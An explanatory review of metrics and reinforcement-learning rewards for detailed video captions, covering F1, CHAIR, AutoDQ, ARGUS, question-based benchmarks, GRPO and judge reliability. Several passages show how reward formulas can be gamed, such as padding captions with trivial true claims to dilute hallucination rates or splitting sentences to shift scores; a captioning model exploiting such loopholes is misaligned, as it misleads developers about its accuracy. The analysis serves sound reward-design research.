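# Descriptive Detail and Hallucination When Rewarding Video Captions

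## How a video description is scored and trained

Video captioning means automatically writing a text that describes a video. Older datasets pair each clip with a single short sentence. Current vision-language models, which take in images or video frames and produce text, can write a paragraph or more about the people and objects in view, their actions, the order of events and the setting. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Tarsier*, call this fine-grained video description and say the text should cover every notable event without introducing any that never happened. This is hard even for short clips. The 1,000 clips in their test set, DREAM-1K, last 8.9 seconds on average, yet a typical clip contains about six events, and human annotators needed about 59 words to describe it.

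A captioner, a model that writes video descriptions, can invent details or omit real ones. Each statement it adds could be wrong, so a developer who rewards detail may also reward invention. Punishing only errors may instead produce a captioner that makes few specific claims.

### What the descriptions are for

Much of this text is used to train other models. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote the captions of three video datasets with their own captioner, then trained one small vision-language model on the old captions and another on the new ones. The model trained on the new captions did better on 25 of 27 benchmark scores.

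Text-to-video generators also learn from pairs of clips and captions. The technical report *Seedance 1.0* (2025) treats captions as a large influence on how well a generator follows instructions. In a 200-sample test in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), the generator Wan2.2 followed prompts better when its training captions came from a specially trained captioner than when they came from an off-the-shelf one. It is harder to test on real footage which caption errors are harmful, so Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Alphabet*, rendered clips of coloured letters drifting over a black background, corrupted the captions by known amounts and trained generators from scratch on them. Missing details harmed the generators, but wrong details harmed them more. Generators trained on corrupted captions needed up to two to four times the computation to reach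 the same validation loss. The size of the effect may not carry over to real footage, which is very different from drifting letters.

Captions can also be used in place of the video. *EgoCaptioner* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes personal assistants that search captions of first-person video to answer questions about the wearer's day, and robotics work that uses timestamped captions to select training data. Researchers also test captions by having a language model answer questions about the video from the caption alone. The model can't answer a question if the caption omits the relevant detail, and it may answer wrongly if the caption invents one.

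Audio description is a spoken account of what a film shows, for blind and low-vision audiences. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026), two professional describers marked errors in human and machine scripts without being told which was which. The German describer found about 0.1 errors per description in the human scripts and 1.1 in those from a GPT-4o system; the Italian describer found 0.4 and 2.6. The human errors were mostly in grammar and fluency, whereas the machine scripts also contained wrong actions and invented events. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the study had one annotator per language and newer releases have since replaced the models it tested. The kind of error matters more, since a blind viewer may have no way to notice a false event.

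### Why no program can check a description

A mathematics problem usually has one final answer, so a few lines of code can check a model's answer. *CapRL++* (2026), a paper on training image and video captioners, calls reward design straightforward for objective tasks and challenging for captioning. According to the earlier *CapRL* (2025), captioning is challenging because a single image can have several valid descriptions.

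The right amount of detail also depends on the activity and the reader. When the camera wearer handles an object, Tang and colleagues want the caption to record what each hand does; when the wearer walks, they want the route and the landmarks. A reader could always ask for more, such as the colour of the floor tiles. Zheng and colleagues conclude that full recall, a caption that leaves nothing out, is "fundamentally ill-defined" for real videos. They can define it for their letters only because a program drew the letters and kept a record of every font, colour, size and path, which nobody has for a film clip.

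Developers therefore often have a judge, usually another large model, compare the captioner's text with a reference caption that a person or a stronger model has written for the same video. Both the reference and the judge are fallible. Gao and colleagues take their references from Gemini 3.0 Pro and treat them as a partial description of the video. *CapRL++* warns that judges' built-in biases can push a captioner towards verbose or very brief text.

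### Claims, inventions and omissions

A 100-word caption is seldom entirely right or entirely wrong, so finer-grained scoring methods first split it into claims, usually with a language model. A claim is one checkable statement, such as "the woman picks up a red cup", and an event is a claim about something happening. A hallucination is a claim the video does not support. An omission is something salient in the video that the caption leaves out.

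In a hypothetical clip, a woman fills a red cup at a kitchen tap, carries it to the window and empties it over a potted plant. A captioner might invent an object, such as a cat on the windowsill, or an action, such as the woman sipping from the cup on the way. It might also put real events in the wrong order ("She waters the plant, then fills the cup") or add a cause that no frame shows ("She waters the plant because she is leaving on a trip"). The caption "a woman waters a plant" avoids all these errors but omits the tap and the cup.

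*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, divides these errors by origin into dynamic distortion and content fabrication. In dynamic distortion, the model detects the right things but gets their order, duration, number or identity wrong, as in the reversed watering. In content fabrication, the visual evidence is missing and the model fills in what usually goes with such a scene. The sip would be a fabrication, since cups often go with drinking. *MVRCap* (2026) uses a similar list in training, where its judge checks for invented objects, invented or contradicted actions, and events out of sequence.

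Claims about causes are hard to classify. Huang and colleagues define a video hallucination as plausible text that contradicts the visible evidence. The trip doesn't meet that definition, because nothing in the clip contradicts it, but it does meet the wider one, which includes any claim without support. The choice of definition therefore changes how many hallucinations are counted. In the test set of *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a paper on rewarding image captions, an extra claim counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it, whereas Gao and colleagues give no credit to any claim that their verifier finds unsupported. They also show a real example from a SpongeBob cartoon, in which a model without their training described the impact lines drawn around a sack as water spraying out and drenching SpongeBob, which is plausible but not shown in the frames.

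### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the caption's claims that the judge finds correct. Recall, or coverage, is the share of the reference's claims that the caption contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so perfect precision cannot make up for very low recall.

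Scoring methods differ in what they count as correct. Wang and colleagues count an event as correct if the reference caption entails it, so a true detail missing from the reference counts as an error. Gao and colleagues instead have a model check each claim against the video.

As an invented example, suppose the reference contains 10 facts. A terse caption makes 3 claims, all true and in the reference. A long caption makes 16 claims, 6 of them false.

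| | Terse caption | Long caption |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 3 | 16 |
| True and in the reference | 3 | 8 |
| True but absent from the reference | 0 | 2 |
| False | 0 | 6 |
| Precision against the reference | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| F1 against the reference | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Precision against the video | 1.0 | 0.63 |

The long caption has a much higher F1 than the terse one, even though more than a third of its claims are false and the terse caption has no errors. With the same ten true claims and 14 false ones, the long caption would still lead, with an F1 of 0.47. Checking precision against the video restores credit for the two true extra claims, which raises the long caption's F1 to 0.70 and widens the gap.

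F1 does penalise false claims, and the same long caption would score 0.80 against the reference without its six. A problem arises when a captioner cannot distinguish its false claims from its accurate ones, because it can then only write more or fewer of both.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good captions collected by the developer. Training raises the probability of each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the caption, given the video and the tokens before it. Tang and colleagues use 50,000 examples at this stage and Gao and colleagues use about 78,000, both with captions from stronger models. Wang and colleagues rely more on people, and their fine-tuning data include 100,000 movie clips that annotators described at several levels of detail.

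SFT never scores captions that the captioner generates itself. Gao and colleagues see two problems with this. The captioner is trained only to continue text its teacher wrote, so it scarcely learns to recover from its own mistakes, which compound over a long caption. It also tends to copy the teacher's style and confidence without the teacher's visual grounding.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

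Reinforcement learning works on the captioner's own output. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train a language model on mathematics, and caption researchers have taken it over with little change. One round goes like this:

1. The captioner writes several different captions for the same video, by random sampling. Tang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues and *ClaimDiff-RL* all use groups of eight.
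2. A reward function gives each caption one number.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each caption's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the caption's advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens of captions with a positive advantage more likely and those of captions with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of the step, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference model, usually the SFT model.

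For caption *i* with reward *r*, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Older methods train a second large model to estimate a response's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation but makes every judgement relative. If all eight captions contain the same invented detail, it lowers all eight scores, subtracting the mean largely cancels the effect, and nothing in that round discourages the invention. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges advantages in groups whose scores vary little. With a fallible judge, a small difference in scores may then change the captioner as much as a large one.

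The averaging method also matters when captions differ in length. Shao and colleagues average each response over its own tokens. Tang and colleagues average over all the tokens in the group, which gives a long caption more total weight than a short one.

A caption's single score can combine different qualities before GRPO uses it. For captions with timed steps, Tang and colleagues add 0.6 times the F1 over facts, 0.2 times a timing score and 0.2 times a style score, so good timing and fluent writing can offset some false claims. GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token in the caption.

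As a hypothetical example, the two captions from the table could belong to a group of four in which the other two score 0.50 and 0.54. The mean is then 0.53 and the standard deviation about 0.06. The long caption gets an advantage of about +1.5, so the update reinforces all of its sentences, including those that state the six invented details. The terse caption gets about −1.2, so the model becomes less likely to generate its three true claims.

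*Zoom-Zero* (2025), a paper on finding the right moment in a video, works through a similar case with five responses and two rewards, one for the answer and one for the timing. A response with a timing reward of zero had a total advantage of +0.06, while one with a timing reward of 0.8 had −0.58. Every token in the badly timed response therefore received positive credit. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides credit differently, giving more of a good response's credit to the tokens that depend most on the image and the question.

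Training over thousands of groups corrects some of the misplaced credit. An invented detail that appears mostly in low-scoring captions should become less likely overall, even if a few rounds made it more likely. But one that keeps appearing alongside good coverage, as the six false claims do here, can continue to become more likely.

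## Counting invented and missing content

To count the errors in a caption, a developer has to choose a unit (an object word, an event, a sentence or the answer to a question) and something to check it against. The count also needs a denominator, because a long caption has more room for errors than a short one. The choice of denominator can greatly affect the result. Two captioners with the same hallucination rate of 20% may still differ greatly in how many false statements they write and how much of the video they cover.

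### Object words in image captions

An early and influential measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced it in 2018, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, for short captions of still images. They used COCO, a dataset in which people had labelled 80 types of object. A script finds the object words in a caption, maps synonyms to one of the 80 types, and checks whether that type appears in the image's labels or in the captions that people wrote for the image. The method has two versions, one per object and one per caption:

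$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In one frame of the hypothetical kitchen clip, a woman empties a red cup over a potted plant. The caption "A woman waters a potted plant from a red cup while a cat watches" names four objects from COCO's list (person, potted plant, cup and cat), but there is no cat in the frame. The per-object rate is therefore 25%, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated. If the caption left out the cat but wrongly described the cup as blue, or the woman as drinking from it, the per-object and per-caption rates would both be zero, because colours and actions are not object words.

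Padding a caption with correct objects lowers the per-object rate without removing any errors. If the captioner also names a sink, a bowl, a spoon and a chair that are in the frame, the rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, but the caption still includes the invented cat. The per-caption rate, by contrast, penalizes longer captions even when the captioner is equally reliable. If a captioner gets 5% of objects wrong, independently of each other, about 14% of its captions will contain an error when each names three objects, and about 54% when each names fifteen. The per-caption rate also treats one invented object and five as the same.

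Neither version penalises omission, so "a person" gets a perfect score as a caption for the kitchen frame. In *ARGUS*, a benchmark for video captions, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues point out that a model can avoid every falsehood by producing an empty string. They conclude that a hallucination measure is meaningless without a second measure of completeness.

### Events, checked in both directions

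For longer texts, researchers used to count the word sequences that a caption shares with a reference caption. Wang and colleagues object that two good descriptions of the same clip may share very few. Others had asked ChatGPT to rate descriptions from 1 to 5, but nobody can say what a 3 means or whether it means the same thing for two different videos. Wang and colleagues' own method, AutoDQ (Automatic Description Quality), works as follows:

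1. A language model extracts a list of events from the captioner's text and another list from the reference caption.
2. A language model decides, for each event in the reference, whether the captioner's text entails it. The share of events that pass is the recall.
3. It does the same in the other direction, checking each of the captioner's events against the reference. The share that pass is the precision.
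4. The scores for all the clips go into one precision and one recall for the whole test set, and F1 follows from those two numbers.

The original version used GPT-3.5 Turbo for extraction and entailment. The judge receives only the two texts, not the video.

In the kitchen clip, the reference might list three events: the woman fills a cup at the tap, carries it to the window and empties it over a plant. Suppose a captioner writes that she fills a cup, takes a sip, wipes her hand on her apron and pours the water over a plant. She never drinks. She does wipe her hand, but the annotator didn't think it worth mentioning. Two of the captioner's four events match the reference, so precision is 0.5. They cover two of the three reference events, so recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. AutoDQ counts the sip and the wiped hand equally against precision because neither is in the reference. A judge who could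 see the video would count the wiped hand as correct and put precision at 0.75.

Wang and colleagues built DREAM-1K as the test set for this method. It has 200 clips from each of five sources: live-action films, animated films, stock footage, YouTube and TikTok-style short videos. They picked the clips by hand so that each contains at least one event that no single frame can reveal, and asked annotators to cover all events, actions and motions. The scores therefore mainly reflect how well a captioner describes what happens in a clip, and depend little on how well it describes static objects such as furniture.

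Averaging precision and recall over clips before computing F1 hides how errors are spread. Suppose one caption has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and a caption for another clip has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.0. Average precision and recall are both 0.6, so F1 is also 0.6, but each caption's own F1 is only 0.33. This is acceptable in a benchmark, but a reward has to score captions one at a time, so a captioner's test-set F1 may be much higher than the rewards it would receive.

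As a check on AutoDQ, annotators compared pairs of descriptions for 300 clips without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Tarsier-34B, Wang and colleagues' larger model, on 71.7% of clips and PLLaVA-34B on 20.3%; the models' F1 scores were 36.3 and 28.2. They also preferred Tarsier to GPT-4V, which had an F1 of 34.4, by 50.0% to 37.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 of 36.2 was almost the same as Tarsier's, but Gemini had higher recall (34.8 against 32.4) and lower precision (37.6 against 41.4). Annotators preferred Gemini slightly more often, by 34.7% to 28.0%, perhaps because they gave coverage more weight than it has in F1. However, the difference is only about 20 clips, which is too few to be sure.

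### Sentences and the order of events

AutoDQ tests events one at a time, so a caption can put every event in the wrong order and still score well. Rawal and colleagues designed ARGUS to penalize such errors. Its 500 clips average 26 seconds, and its human captions average 477 words, far longer than DREAM-1K's.

GPT-4o, as the judge, compares the captioner's text with the human caption and gives each of the captioner's sentences three labels. The first classifies the sentence as summary, visual description or dynamic action. The second records whether the human caption entails the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. The third is the line of the human caption that supports the sentence, if there is one.

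ARGUS gives a 1-point penalty to every sentence that the human caption does not entail. An undetermined sentence gets the same penalty as a contradicted one, so true details that the annotator left out count against the captioner here too. A supported summary or visual description gets no penalty. For supported actions, ARGUS adds 0.1 points for each pair that appears in the wrong order. An algorithm searches for the matching between the two captions with the lowest total penalty. Without this search, an invented event that resembled a distant line in the human caption could make the correct events around it look misplaced.

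The last step divides the cost by the highest cost the caption could have had. With *n* sentences, of which *d* are supported actions, the hallucination score is

$$\text{ArgusCost-H} = 100 \times \frac{\text{observed cost}}{(n-d) + 0.1 \times \frac{d(d-1)}{2}}$$

The omission score, ArgusCost-O, comes from swapping the two texts, so that each human sentence needs support from the captioner's.

ArgusCost-H can differ from the percentage of false sentences because correctly described actions can add less to its denominator than correct descriptions of the setting. Suppose a caption has ten sentences and three are unsupported. If the other seven correctly describe the setting, the denominator is 10 and the score is 30. If they instead correctly describe seven actions in the right order, the denominator is 3 + 2.1 and the score rises to 59. A caption with no unsupported sentences can also score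 badly if its actions are out of order. If "She waters the plant. Then she fills the cup" describes two true actions in the wrong order, it scores 100, the highest score two supported actions can get.

This matters little for a rough ranking of models, but anyone reusing the formula as a reward should be more careful. When a caption contains errors, adding a true sentence about the scenery usually lowers its score by more than adding a true action does, until the caption already has ten correct actions. The formula also counts whole sentences, so a sentence with five true details and one false one is penalized as much as a sentence that is entirely false, and a captioner could change its score by splitting its sentences.

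ARGUS shows why hallucination and omission need separate scores. Among the 23 models tested, GPT-4o had a hallucination score of about 44, and LLaVA-Next-Video, an open model trained on pairs of better and worse answers, scored 45. But LLaVA-Next-Video's omission score was 85, compared with about 60 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, which had the lowest hallucination score (41). Rawal and colleagues infer that LLaVA-Next-Video leaves out details it is unsure of.

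### Separate missing and hallucination rates

Another test set, made for the captioning model video-SALMONN 2, covers sounds as well as images. It reports the percentage of events that a caption misses and the percentage that it hallucinates, and leaves them as two numbers. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OMNI-CAPTIONER*, collected published results on it:

| Captioner | Missing rate (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
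|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 56.8 | 8.9 |
| Omni-Captioner-7B | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| video-SALMONN 2-7B | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, without sound | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, without sound | 23.3 | 27.4 |

VideoLLaMA2 has the lowest hallucination rate but misses more than half of the events. LLaVA-OneVision is worse than Omni-Captioner on both rates, so it ranks lower however the two errors are weighted. The ranking of Omni-Captioner and video-SALMONN 2 depends on that weighting, which the table doesn't specify. The models without sound were also at a disadvantage because they could identify a noise only from what was on screen.

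A reader needs to know what each of the two rates is a percentage of. To calculate a hallucination rate, a developer could reasonably divide the number of hallucinations by the number of claims in the caption or by the number of facts in the reference. If a caption has 16 claims, 6 of them false, and its reference has 10 facts, the rate is 38% by the first method and 60% by the second. If the captioner then adds ten true but trivial claims that aren't in the reference, the rate per claim drops to 23%, while the rate per reference fact stays at 60%. A reward that divides by the number of claims therefore lets the captioner lower its hallucination rate by adding trivia, without removing any errors.

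### Questions put to the caption

Another approach is to ask a language model questions about the video, giving it only the caption. The model needs a way to mark a question as unanswerable from the caption, so that omissions can be counted separately from inventions.

A reader of the caption answers these questions. Some older benchmarks instead ask the captioner yes-or-no questions while it has access to the video. Rawal and colleagues show why this is a poor substitute. In one of their examples, a model correctly confirmed that a clip contained one chameleon, then wrote a caption describing two. Some of the questions also reveal their own answers. On part of one such benchmark, VideoHallucer, GPT-4o answered 32.5% of question pairs correctly without any video, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

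VCapsBench, a benchmark by Shi-Xue Zhang and colleagues, puts human-checked questions to a text-only model, which has three possible answers. Gao and colleagues report three figures from it. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, coverage is the share that the caption gives the model enough information to answer, and the inconsistency rate measures wrong answers. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, accuracy is 70.29% and coverage is 83.13%, which leaves 12.84 wrong answers per 100 questions. The reported inconsistency rate is 15.44%, which is 12.84 divided by 83.13. The same calculation reproduces the reported rate for every other model except Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for which it gives 9.7% instead of 16.02%. The inconsistency rate therefore appears to be a share of answered questions, not of all questions.

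That makes the inconsistency rate a fair measure of how far to trust what a caption says, but a poor measure of how many errors there are. Tarsier2-7B, a small successor to Wang and colleagues' first models, has an inconsistency rate of 13.89%, only slightly below Gemini's. But its captions cover just 44.73% of the questions, so they lead to about 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, half as many as Gemini's.

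Ma and colleagues use a fill-in-the-blank test instead. Their benchmark, Omni-Cloze, has about 2,000 clips and 70,000 blanks. Each clip comes with a passage in which some details are masked. A language model reads the captioner's text and fills each blank by choosing from several options, including "Not Given". For the kitchen clip, a blank might read "The woman fills a ___ cup", with the options red, blue, white and Not Given. If the caption is "a woman waters a plant", the model should choose Not Given, which counts as an omission. If the caption wrongly says the cup is blue, the model will choose blue, which counts as a hallucination.

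The language model fills all the blanks for a caption in one call. Ma and colleagues count 38 calls per caption for VDC, an earlier benchmark that generates and answers separate short questions. In reinforcement learning, a captioner may write eight captions per video, and scoring them would take 8 calls with the blanks and 304 with VDC.

The denominator here is a fixed list of questions, so adding trivial details cannot dilute the score. But an invention counts only if it affects the answer to one of the questions. If no question concerns the windowsill, a captioner can invent any number of objects on it without penalty, whereas AutoDQ and ARGUS would penalize each one. A reward made only of such questions would therefore need another check on claims that no question covers.

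The questions also reflect the preferences of whoever wrote them. Ma and colleagues' own captioner scores highest on their Omni-Cloze benchmark, with 56.4% accuracy against 43.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark's passages come from Omni-Detective, the pipeline that also produced the captioner's training data. Human annotators corrected the underlying descriptions, which should remove most factual errors, but the captioner has still learned to mention the kinds of detail that the pipeline tends to include. It also does well on the video-SALMONN 2 test set, which suggests that this overlap does not fully explain its lead.

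### The same F1 from different captioners

Quite different pairs of precision and recall can give the same F1, as in the 2026 results for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro from Gao and colleagues. The last three rows of the table follow from the accuracy and coverage rates that Gao and colleagues report for VCapsBench.

| | Seed 2.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Tarsier2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
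| DREAM-1K precision | 32.97 | 42.67 | 41.50 |
| DREAM-1K recall | 50.80 | 39.26 | 38.80 |
| DREAM-1K F1 | 39.99 | 40.89 | 40.10 |
| VCapsBench, right answers per 100 questions | 60.4 | 70.3 | 38.5 |
| VCapsBench, wrong answers | 10.3 | 12.8 | 6.2 |
| VCapsBench, questions left open | 29.3 | 16.9 | 55.3 |

Seed and Gemini are less than one point apart on F1, but Seed's recall is 11.5 points higher and its precision 9.7 points lower. These scores give a rough estimate of the events in each caption. The average DREAM-1K reference has 6.3 events, of which Seed covers about 3.2 and Gemini about 2.5. If each covered event corresponds to one event in the caption, the precision scores imply nearly 10 events in Seed's caption and nearly 6 in Gemini's. About 6.5 of Seed's events and 3.3 of Gemini's then have no support in the reference. Compared with Gemini, Seed therefore adds less than one correct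 event per clip and roughly doubles the number of unsupported ones, with almost no loss in F1.

Someone indexing footage for search might accept that exchange, because a search for an event won't find a clip whose caption omits it, but someone writing audio description probably would not. Neither can make that choice from F1 alone.

On VCapsBench the order reverses. Seed's captions leave more questions unanswered than Gemini's and give fewer wrong answers, so it would be premature to conclude that Seed invents more in general. A captioner's operating point, the balance it strikes between invention and omission, depends partly on what the test covers. Seed may list many small actions, which DREAM-1K counts, and say less about the other things VCapsBench covers, but the published scores alone can't confirm this.

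Two models can score alike on DREAM-1K, which tests descriptions of events, even when one writes much more detailed captions. Tarsier2-7B, which was built to describe events, comes within about 1.2 points of Gemini on precision, recall and F1. Yet its captions leave 55% of VCapsBench questions unanswered, against 17% for Gemini's. The Tarsier2 scores on DREAM-1K are the ones its developers had already published, so differences of a point or so between columns may come from the test conditions.

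Those conditions include the prompt and the number of frames. When Wang and colleagues tested models on DREAM-1K, they gave GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini more specific instructions than the default "Describe the video in detail" because this produced better results. Rawal and colleagues gave most models 16 frames per clip. In a separate test on 50 clips, Gemini-2.0-Flash's hallucination score improved by about 10% when it received 64 frames instead of 2, while Qwen2.5-VL's first improved and then got worse. All the models they tested omitted less with more frames. Comparisons of a captioner before and after training should therefore use the same prompt and frames, or some of the apparent change will come from the setup.

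### Errors in the reference

Gemini 3.0 Pro's DREAM-1K precision of 42.67 means that 57% of the events in its captions had no support in the reference. On VCapsBench, only about 15% of the answers its captions gave were wrong. The two tests cover different videos and kinds of content, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the unsupported events happened and the annotators left them out. The references are short, and current models can easily write several times as much.

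References can be wrong as well as short. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, experienced annotators reviewed eight widely used video datasets, including DREAM-1K. They found captions that mislabeled forward camera movement as a zoom, left out camera shake or focus changes, or described a scene as "inspiring". Other captions put events in the wrong order, mentioned objects that weren't there, or confused a person's right hand with the hand on the right of the frame.

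An omission in the reference lowers AutoDQ's precision, as with the wiped hand. An invented event in the reference lowers recall for every captioner that correctly leaves it out, and in training it would reward a captioner for making the same mistake. A vague or subjective phrase may be impossible to match.

The critics' list of faults describes the eight datasets together, so it gives no error rate for DREAM-1K. Much of what they find missing, such as camera angle and lens effects, is content that their own captioning specification requires. They developed that specification with more than 100 professional video creators, and DREAM-1K's annotators had a different assignment. The complaint about inaccurate and invented details is harder to dismiss, because those are errors under any assignment.

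### Errors by the judge

A judge with access to the video or image relies less on the reference, but its scores then depend on how accurately it interprets what is shown. *ClaimDiff-RL* includes one of the more detailed checks of this accuracy, on still images. In its diagnostic test, Gemini 3 Pro compares a caption with a human one, lists contradictions, extra claims and missing facts, and checks the contradictions and extra claims against the image. Three experts reviewed about 300 of its labels, from about 100 samples, and found 87% correct.

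The 87% figure may be good enough for an average over many captions, but it is less reassuring for a single caption. If the same error rate applied to every claim in a 16-claim caption, the judge would get about two wrong, which could easily decide which of two similar captions scores higher. The audit also covers only the labels the judge produced. The experts never saw invented details that the judge overlooked, so the 87% is weak evidence of how many errors the judge misses.

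A second test in the paper compares Gemini's counts with GPT-5.2's on the same captions. The Spearman correlation was 0.537 for hallucinations and 0.334 for missing facts, where 1 means the two judges put the captions in exactly the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. *ClaimDiff-RL* takes this agreement as evidence that its main conclusions don't depend on one judge. That seems fair for conclusions about averages, where much of the noise cancels out. But a correlation of 0.334 is weak support for using either judge's count of missing facts to rank individual captions.

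The lower agreement on omissions is not surprising. A judge verifying a claim has to look for one specific thing, such as a red cup, but to find an omission it has to identify everything in the image that the caption leaves out and decide which of those details were important enough to include. Two careful people could disagree about which details were important without either being wrong.

The third test removed the human caption and asked Gemini to judge from the image alone. The captions were the same 160 as before, but the judge found fewer errors in them:

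| | With human reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Captions with a hallucination | 111 | 77 |

*ClaimDiff-RL* offers a plausible explanation for the drop: the reference suggests where to look. A judge that reads "three chairs" in the human caption will check the number of chairs, which it might never do otherwise. This is more plausible than the reference misleading the judge into reporting errors that weren't there, which the expert audit makes unlikely to be the main cause. If 13% of the 1.52 hallucinations per caption were mistaken, that would be about 0.2, well short of the 0.55 drop.

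A reference can be useful even when it is incomplete. AutoDQ uses the reference both to find possible errors and to decide whether they are errors, and the second use causes it to count true details as false when the reference omits them. A judge can instead use the reference to list what to check, then check each item against the video. It will still miss some inventions about things the reference doesn't mention. If developers drop the reference to save the cost of writing one, their measured hallucination rate will probably fall because the judge misses more inventions.

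### Agreement with people

The agreement figures for ARGUS and Omni-Cloze look much better than those from *ClaimDiff-RL*. In a human study of ARGUS, people agreed with the judge 91.26% of the time on average, and most disagreements concerned fine visual details. Rawal and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the judge with four other language models on a sample of 50 clips. Their rankings of captioners correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92 or higher. This eases the worry that GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, favored its own captions.

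For Omni-Cloze, Ma and colleagues had annotators compare two models' captions of the same clip for detail, then turned their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Omni-Cloze accuracy correlated with these scores at 0.91, compared with 0.86 for VDC and 0.83 for the video-SALMONN 2 test set. This is good evidence that Omni-Cloze accuracy tracks people's sense of detail, but almost no evidence that the benchmark's hallucination rate tracks their sense of accuracy. A captioner that writes long, confident and partly invented descriptions might do well in such a comparison, particularly if the annotators don't check every claim.

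The ranking correlations for both benchmarks also compare whole models, which is much easier than scoring captions for a reward. Even a noisy judge can tell a weak captioner from a strong one when its scores are averaged over many clips. In GRPO, the judge has to compare several captions of the same video by the same captioner, and these may differ by only a few claims. *ClaimDiff-RL*'s caption-by-caption correlations are closer to this task, and they are far lower. A developer choosing a judge for training could test it directly by having people mark the errors in several captions of one clip and checking whether the judge ranks them in the same order.

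## Evidence that longer descriptions contain more invention

A long caption usually contains more false statements than a short one. The simplest explanation is that the captioner makes more claims and gets the same share of them wrong. The share may also rise as the caption grows, either because each new sentence depends partly on the text before it or because the later claims are harder. Captions tend to start with large, obvious things and move on to small or uncertain ones, which a captioner might get wrong wherever in the caption it mentioned them.

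All three explanations can be true at once, but they have different remedies. If a captioner gets one claim in six wrong however much it writes, halving the length of its captions removes true and false claims in equal proportion and leaves precision unchanged. If errors come from the captioner relying on its own earlier text, describing parts of the scene separately might give the same details with fewer errors. If the later details are hard to see, the captioner needs more frames or better vision, or it should leave those details out.

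A longer caption can be more likely to contain an error just because it makes more claims. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect errors in image captions, contains about 104,300 sentences from several captioning models, and 16,800 of them (16%) are incorrect. If errors at that rate were independent, 58% of five-sentence captions and 83% of ten-sentence captions would contain at least one incorrect sentence. For many of the models, the most common errors concern attributes such as colour and texture. This may be because attributes are harder to describe than objects, or only because captions mention a lot of them.

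### Short and long captions of the same images

In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked two older models for short and long captions of COCO images. The table gives CHAIR's per-object and per-caption hallucination rates, in percent.

| Prompt | InstructBLIP, objects | InstructBLIP, captions | mPLUG-Owl, objects | mPLUG-Owl, captions |
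|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a short caption | 2.43 | 3.13 | 22.81 | 60.55 |
| Create a textual summary | 4.95 | 6.51 | 22.98 | 61.33 |
| Provide a detailed description | 27.01 | 60.91 | 26.03 | 71.39 |
| Create a detailed textual summary | 25.80 | 59.11 | 24.25 | 66.31 |

Nguyen and colleagues put the increase for InstructBLIP at around tenfold. A larger number of claims alone can't explain it. At an error rate of 2.43% per object, a caption would have to name about 38 objects to have a 61% chance of containing an error, and COCO labels only 80 types of object. The error rate per object must have risen too, as the table shows.

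mPLUG-Owl's rates hardly changed. Its accuracy may not depend on length, but it more likely ignored the request for a short caption. The table gives no caption lengths, though the two rates allow a rough estimate. If errors were independent, mPLUG-Owl's "short" captions would have to name between three and four objects each to produce these figures, compared with about 1.3 for InstructBLIP's short captions and 3 for its long ones. Errors probably cluster in some captions, so the real numbers are likely higher, but mPLUG-Owl's short captions do look more like InstructBLIP's long ones.

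Nguyen and colleagues therefore controlled the request but not the length of the caption. A request for detail also changes what the captioner tries to describe, so the InstructBLIP result can't separate the effect of longer text from the effect of describing harder objects. The increase may also differ in size for current models. In the same paper, LLaVA-NeXT, a somewhat newer model, had a per-object rate of 13.0%, about half of InstructBLIP's.

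Many methods for reducing hallucination also shorten captions, so their results provide evidence of what happens to invention when length falls. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one such method, VTI, reduced the average caption from about 96 words to 78. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 53% to 36%, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented did not improve. Shorter captions with a constant error rate per object would explain only part of this drop. If errors were independent, cutting 18% of the objects would lower the share of captions with an invented object only to about 46%. Either VTI removed object names faster than other words, or the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer captions.

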